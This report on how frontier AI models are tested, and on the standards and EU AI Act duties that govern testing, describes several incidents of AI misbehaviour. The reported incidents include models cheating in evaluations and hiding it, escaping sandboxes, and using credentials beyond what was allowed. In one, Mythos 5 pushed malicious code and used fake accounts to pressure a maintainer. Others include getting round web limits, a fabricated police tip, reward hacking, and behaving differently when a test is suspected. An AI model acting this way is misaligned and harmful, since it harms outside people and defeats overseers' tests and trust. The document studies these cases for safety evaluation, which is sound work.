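Biology tests are harder to automate, so developers watch experts use the model on harmless substitutes for dangerous work. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours for a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Expert graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. According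 to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was strong at literature review and computation but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

The figures of 15 days and 13 participants are people's guesses about work they did not do, not measured differences. According to the card, the teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, so a better-equipped group might have got more out of the model. This elicitation problem makes the low feasibility scores slightly less reassuring.

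### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give only one group the model, and measure how much better that group does. This difference is the uplift. In November 2026 CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST (called CAISI earlier in the year), published a draft guide to these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. It is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027, so there is no settled official method yet, and researchers are basing their studies on trials in medicine and social science.

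Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow four kinds of validity from those fields. In a study of weapons-related laboratory work they would apply roughly as follows:

- **Internal validity** means that the model caused the difference. If members of the other group secretly use a chatbot at home, the study will understate the uplift.
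- **Construct validity** means that the task stands for the real danger. Growing a harmless bacterium is safe to test, but some dangerous steps may be much harder.
- **External validity** means that the result carries over to other people and places. Students earning a fee may give up sooner than a determined terrorist.
- **Statistical conclusion validity** means that there are enough participants, and a sound enough analysis, to support the conclusion.

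A fifth principle covers transparency and letting others repeat and verify the work. This is difficult to apply here because publishing the full task could help people who intend harm.

Suppose 60 volunteers with some biology training attempt a harmless laboratory task. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use the internet and the model. Six of the 30 without the model succeed (20%), and 12 of the 30 with it (40%). The measured uplift is 20 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval is:

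(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The interval is 20 ± 23 points, or −3 to +43. A safety study has to show that the uplift is below some acceptable limit, so the figure to check is the upper end, and an uplift of 43 points would be alarming. A careless developer might notice only that the interval includes zero, report "no statistically significant uplift", and release the model. With 120 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 31 points.

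The choice of comparison group can affect a test's result as much as the model does. OpenAI's framework measures how much a model helps with weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison group can use last year's chatbot instead, the test measures only the latest improvement. Six generations of models could then each add five points and pass, even though together they had added 30.

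Small gains can also multiply over a long project. If building a weapon takes five independent steps and a model raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%. An uplift study usually covers only one or two steps because it is slow and expensive to run.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on uplift studies. Two of the remedies it identifies are shared libraries of standard tasks and test infrastructure with recorded versions. Version records are important because a developer may update a model during a study, in which case the last participants would use a different version from the first.

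### Safeguards and conduct

Once the developer knows what a model can do, it tests whether the safeguards stop the wrong users from using those abilities. These tests cover the whole system, so their results don't automatically apply to another system built on the same model. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, share an underlying model and therefore capability results, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and hacking. The testers attack the filters and refusals as they would any other defence, so the earlier warnings about attackers who adapt also apply.

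The conduct tests examine what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic looked at agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them.

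One test of model behaviour uses a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with deliberate weak points. Anthropic's testers count how often the model uses passwords, keys or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

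The 3.1% rate comes from scenarios that testers built to tempt the model, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. In a coding test where testers wrote the start of the model's output, it behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring found it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The test figure is useful for comparing models, while the monitoring figure is useful for estimating how much trouble to expect.

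### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

After testing, the developer can release the model to everyone, limit it to chosen users or hold it back. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. These organisations could use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic urged them not to run it unmonitored.

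The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much practical gain there was in finding such flaws. That lead is a reasonable ground for a temporary restriction, since it gives defenders some time before other models catch up. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

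### Cheating, worn-out tests and too few runs

Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, and cheating has the opposite effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where the rules limit what the model may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the marking software for the answer. AISI used another language model to spot the attempts and treats its counts as minimums. Its staff also read transcripts by hand and believe no undetected cheating inflated the results they have published.

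Asking the models does not solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always mention it either.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions appeared in the model's training data. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, and safer than it is on a test of good conduct. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. Failing a test can help show that a model lacks an ability, but once the model passes nearly everything, the developer has to find a harder test or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model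 needed them.

A single run can mislead as well. In one AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Even assuming the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. At that 21% rate, a team that did only ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of never seeing the behavior.

Evaluators are often short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on them while the models become harder to measure. Reading transcripts for signs of cheating takes many hours, and AISI warns that outside testers under pressure to move quickly may not be able to do it. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could partly solve the time problem by agreeing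 on a minimum testing period and keeping to it even when a rival launches something.

### Models that suspect a test

Many models now write in their reasoning that they may be taking part in a test, and some then behave differently. Testers may have no way to observe how these models behave when they don't suspect a test. In a UK test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

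A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. If suspicion improves conduct slightly, buyers can allow for it, but if it accounts for most of the good conduct, the test shows very little.

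Looking only at the runs in which the model did not suspect a test can leave too few to support a reliable conclusion. If a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs, only four remain. Even if all four are clean, the true failure rate among such runs could be as high as 53%, by the formula for clean runs in the previous section. The four may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because they involved the dullest tasks.

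Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created a hacking test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly convinces itself that real people are simulated could also do so outside a test.

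Anthropic reports a similar result from its own work on other incidents. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. But the company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless until its release. Such access would help, but people who have it can still disagree. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of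 improved training or because they recognised the test. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test could also have either explanation.

### When the test does the damage

In 2026, several tests harmed or endangered people who were not involved in them. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

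That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and nothing else as serious turned up.

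AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of the 43 runs mentioned above, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

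These were hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards, and one could hope that ordinary tests were safer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, weakened that hope. It describes four kinds of unintended action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
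- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports, for example, that in July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint was reasonable, because a tester who does not watch a test as it runs cannot stop it or warn anyone in time.

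*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The access will stay off until the company has checked its security and monitoring, according to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic also thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. But real users often give vague instructions, so a model that is safe only when instructions are precise is not ready for public use.

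The company had already tightened the rules for hacking tests. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways through.
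- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model throughout, and stop the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and it could resume most of them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

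The precautions are clearly necessary, but they make the tests less realistic. A model on a sealed network may find it easier to recognise that it is being tested, and testers learn less about what an attacker with internet access could do. For the most dangerous abilities, a less realistic result is still better than risking harm to people outside the test.

### Testing before the release date

All of these incidents happened during testing or internal use, and several involved models that the public could not yet use. A test that a developer runs just before launch comes too late for such cases. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

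Earlier testing can find problems during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

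Anthropic then tested whether such flaws mattered by training a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. But the experiment is a good reason to check training tasks, since a developer can fix them before a model learns from them.

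AISI wants developers to help work out best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not asking for compulsory rules. For now, each developer largely decides for itself how early to start testing and what finding would make it stop a training run.

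## Who writes the testing standards?

Committees of experts write most formal standards for testing AI. The experts' employers, many of which sell AI, usually pay for their time. The standards are voluntary until a lawmaker, regulator, customer or court makes them binding.

### The writers and their powers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee, SC 42, which is responsible for the 24029 series on robustness and the 42119 series on testing. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and each participating country has one vote. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 44 published standards from SC 42 and 18 from JTC 21 as of July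 2026. The two committees had another 83 in development.

| Writer | What it produces | What it can make binding |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | International standards | Nothing by itself |
| JTC 21 | European standards, some at the European Commission's request | Nothing by itself, but a standard gains legal effect once the Commission cites it |
| NIST | Frameworks, test methods and draft guides for evaluators | Nothing by itself, but lawmakers and agencies can refer to its work |
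| MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics | Shared benchmarks, such as AILuminate, which grades chatbots' answers to hazardous prompts | Nothing, unless a buyer asks for the score |
| Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers | Reports on how its members test for dangerous abilities | Nothing |
| Sector regulators, such as those for medical devices | Rules and guidance for their own products | Approval for sale, where the law requires it |

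NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) lists testing, guidelines and standards among the agency's tasks, but NIST does not regulate AI companies. Sector regulators can use standards the committees have written. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a device maker can declare that it follows one instead of producing all its own evidence.

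Industry groups can move faster than the formal committees because they need no national votes, but they have a conflict of interest. At a July 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025), Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance complained that the people who build models very often also design the benchmarks. On the same panel, Chris Painter of METR said that companies' safety frameworks were voluntary and not standardised, though some laws now require them.

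### From a request to a published standard

The European Commission described the European procedure for writing standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. EN 18286, a standard on quality management for companies that must comply with the AI Act, is an example of how the procedure works.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and issued an amended request in 2025. National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards. A representative of Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286.

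Bisconti and Galisai explain that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to provisions of the law. If the match is vague, a company that follows the standard cannot be sure which legal duties it has met.

The next step is a public enquiry on the draft. National bodies circulate it, take comments from anyone, and vote on it. Under the usual rules, the committee then revises the draft and the national bodies vote formally on the final text. CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that the enquiry on EN 18286 would open within weeks, and by July 2026 Luxembourg's data sheet listed the standard as published.

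A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission is using its own staff to review the AI standards instead of the outside consultants it can call on. Under their checklist, the text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others must be able to reproduce the tests. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

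The international procedure is similar but starts with a vote on whether to take on the project. A new SC 42 project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five must promise to provide experts. The later draft needs the same two-thirds support, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

### How a voluntary document gains force

If a product follows a cited European standard, it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then defend that method point by point, so most companies will probably follow the standard. A 2025 Texas law instead gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework.

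Buyers can make a standard binding without any new law. A hospital buying a sepsis alarm could require the vendor to test it under ISO/IEC 42119-2 and hand over the report. A vendor that failed to do so would be in breach of contract. A government can do the same in its tenders, which affects every company that wants to bid. An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more, when a company can't show that it follows a standard.

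In a negligence case, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can also treat a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Following the standard is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer could likewise be found liable if it met an outdated standard but ignored a cheap, well-known test.

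### Certifying a company or testing a product

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the best-known AI standard that companies can be certified against, is a management standard. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct failings. An outside certifier checks that the organisation does these things. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers.

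Test standards such as the 24029 series concern what a particular system does. A test might show, for example, that version 3.2 of a road-sign classifier kept 90% accuracy on speckled photographs. A 42001 certificate contains no such result. Anthropic announced its 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These incidents do not prove that the certificate was wrong, because it never covered how a model would behave in a sandbox.

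The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the system. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a firm could manage the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity well without helping the people its product harmed.

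Management standards are still worth having. A test report is of little use if nobody in the company has to read it, and a certifier can check that someone is required to. A buyer should ask which parts of the company a certificate covers and ask separately for the product's test results.

### Why Europe's committee fell behind

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025, about two years after requesting them. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The experts writing the standards also had to start before the Act's text was final, and they could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 after the Commission rejected it.

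In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the documents' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the documents fitted together. A year later the European Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged the standards bodies to act.

By then, CEN and CENELEC had taken unusual steps aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active on the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send each to the relevant working group for final comments. The boards also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would address enquiry comments in the next version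 of the standard.

### Speed against consensus

The boards said the measures were exceptional and temporary, and argued that Europe urgently needed the standards. Companies have to prepare for the Act's duties whether or not the standards exist, and small firms can least afford to develop their own methods. The public enquiry remained open to everyone.

Further delay could also have taken the work away from the committee, because the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in place of missing standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plan to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, says the EU should use such specifications only in exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for openness. A shortened committee process may well be more open than one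 run by officials.

The objection is that the formal vote lets national bodies check how the committee handled their comments. Suppose a commenter notices that a draft robustness test lets a developer choose the pass mark after seeing the results. Normally the committee could fix the fault and the national bodies would vote on the corrected text. Under the shortcut, the committee could publish the faulty test and correct it later. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies that used the test would have the presumption of conformity until it was corrected.

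Relying on a small drafting group raises a similar concern. Working groups can comment on its drafts, but shaping a text while writing it is much easier than changing one that colleagues are in a hurry to finish.

The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard, so the shortcut shifts much of the checking from national bodies to the Commission's reviewers. That seems tolerable for a single emergency. The boards promised that work on the next versions would start immediately after publication but gave no date for finishing them. A deadline would have made the arrangement much easier to defend.

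### Who sits on the committees

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, published its own count of JTC 21's members, in which just over half came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission pointed to a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

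Both figures could be right, since a consultant may count as independent in one and as industry in the other. This is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission has no official statistics on this and cannot easily collect them, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Even a headcount would not show how much influence each group has, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft can influence it far more than a volunteer who attends once a month.

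The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude people who work for AI providers. This is a good reason to let them take part, but it does little to justify keeping their employers' names secret.

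EU law gives groups representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers a formal role in standard-setting, and the EU helps fund them. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not just AI. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the committee's work. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle to contribute because the process is long and costly and too few people understand standards.

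Poorer countries have a similar difficulty. Adams said that standard-setting had historically left out developing countries and often created barriers for their economies. She added that testing before deployment is concentrated in places with the money and skills to do it. Having one vote per country does little for a country that cannot pay experts to read the drafts. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, has 28 national delegates for AI standards. Benchmarks can also miss problems, because people who have never worked in a rural African clinic may not think to test for the ways a system would fail there.

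### Who can read the drafts

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through the national bodies, and their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing, without consent, who else was present or whom those people represent. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to open up the process, carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential.

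The EU's Court of Justice has limited secrecy around finished standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the harmonised standards the applicants had requested. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that this case law complicates publication. Documents with legal effects should be free to access, but the standards bodies will need another source of income if fewer people buy copies.

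The ruling did not settle whether drafts must be released. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

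In a reply that the Commission attached to its own answer, CEN and CENELEC cite their confidentiality rule and stress that any interested party can comment during the enquiry. By then, however, the drafters have already made most of the choices. CEN and CENELEC also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the committee's progress, but readers cannot learn from a newsletter who proposed weakening a requirement, or why.

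Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the content of standards before approving them. But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and two days later her office published the request as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are private organisations outside her remit.

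In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standard-setting in general. It would set clearer deadlines, cut the average time from six years to four and let other organisations contribute standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal and says it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), backed by small-business groups, supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation for small firms. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

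Even four years is a long time in AI. A committee that began work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and took four years, would be publishing its standard about now.

### Is the science ready?

A standard for bicycle helmets can assume that two competent laboratories will get nearly the same result from the same helmet. Bisconti and Galisai point out that this assumption often fails for AI, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A laboratory can reduce the variation by fixing the random settings, hardware and software versions. But customers use the model on shared servers with changing loads, so a very repeatable test may use conditions that no customer will meet.

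Red-teaming is even harder to repeat. If a standard lists the attacks to use, developers can prepare for them, but if each laboratory chooses its own, two laboratories may reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. The Commission's checklist, which requires tests to be reproducible and free of arbitrary choices, was not designed for red-teaming.

The product also keeps changing, so testing only at launch would miss later faults, but repeating a full evaluation after every change could cost too much. Many providers rely on other people's data, so a standard that required complete control over that data would rule out legitimate products.

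Bisconti and Galisai argue that committees should go ahead with standards because the legal duties exist with or without them. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence with little means of comparing products. One reason to wait is that a bad test method does more damage once it carries a presumption of conformity, and a slow committee may take years to replace it.

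One proposal would standardise the parts of testing that people can already agree on. A provider would state in advance which changes require a new assessment and supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders could rerun its tests. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the provider would release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. The proposal did not include a trial on real products.

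Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, also favours flexible standards that differ by industry, and would judge risk against what happens without the AI, not against zero risk. That means comparing a sepsis alarm, for example, with doctors working unaided. The comparison is useful where a human already does the job and someone has measured how well, but less useful for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because no existing service provides an error rate for the developer to beat.

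Even so, committees could standardise how laboratories report the effort behind frontier tests well before they agree on pass marks.

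## What must a high-risk AI system show before it is sold in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to test them before sale, document the results and declare that the systems meet the Act's requirements. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

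### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider makes that judgement itself, but must document it before sale and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as by predicting how well someone will do a job, are never exempt.

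AI is also high-risk when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Many lifts and medical devices require such an assessment. The amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, while one that shortens waiting times probably would not.

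Machinery now has a separate track. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The duties on testing

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the main testing rule, first requires the provider to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks through design where technically feasible, and otherwise through safeguards, instructions and training.

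The provider may test the system at any point in development but must test it before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as "in fewer than 2% of cases". A company could still set the threshold after an informal trial, as it could under the ISO/IEC draft on robustness, because Article 9 does not require it to file the threshold with anyone.

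Some risk will remain, and it must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment, but for most systems it will be the provider.

Tests must show that the system meets *Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and errors, and a backup or fail-safe plan can help achieve this. It must also withstand outsiders who tamper with its training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes.

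If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must deal with feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool retrained on the people its customers hired would be learning partly from its own earlier rankings.

The wording is awkward because "appropriate" implies a stopping point, while "as resilient as possible", taken literally, has none. A company can nearly always make a system a little more resilient by spending more. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the article.

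The company must also have a quality management system under Article 17, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring the product. These must state which tests the company runs and how often, and which managers and staff are accountable for what. Article 11 requires the company to prepare technical documentation before sale. This must include the test methods, the data, the logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

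### Who checks the provider's work

Providers show that a system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and credit, Article 43 of the EU AI Act prescribes internal control, meaning that the provider carries out the assessment itself with no outside body involved. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that it developed the product as the documentation describes.

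Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may have to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. The provider may choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. While neither exists for robustness, the provider would have to use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator called a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.

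Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later checks that the provider still follows its procedures. The notified body can demand more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

Regulated products go through the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI requirements added. A notified body assessing a medical device would check its AI in the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers keep that option only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Notified bodies that already work under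 the product laws may assess AI for now if they have shown they are competent, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Internal control is quick and cheap, and it avoids relying on outside assessors, few of whom yet know much about AI in hiring or lending. But it lets the seller choose the tests and judge the results. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other headings without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

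A provider needs a new assessment after substantially modifying a system. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) also lists an exception for urgent cases, such as protecting people's lives, when an authority can allow a system into use before the assessment is finished.

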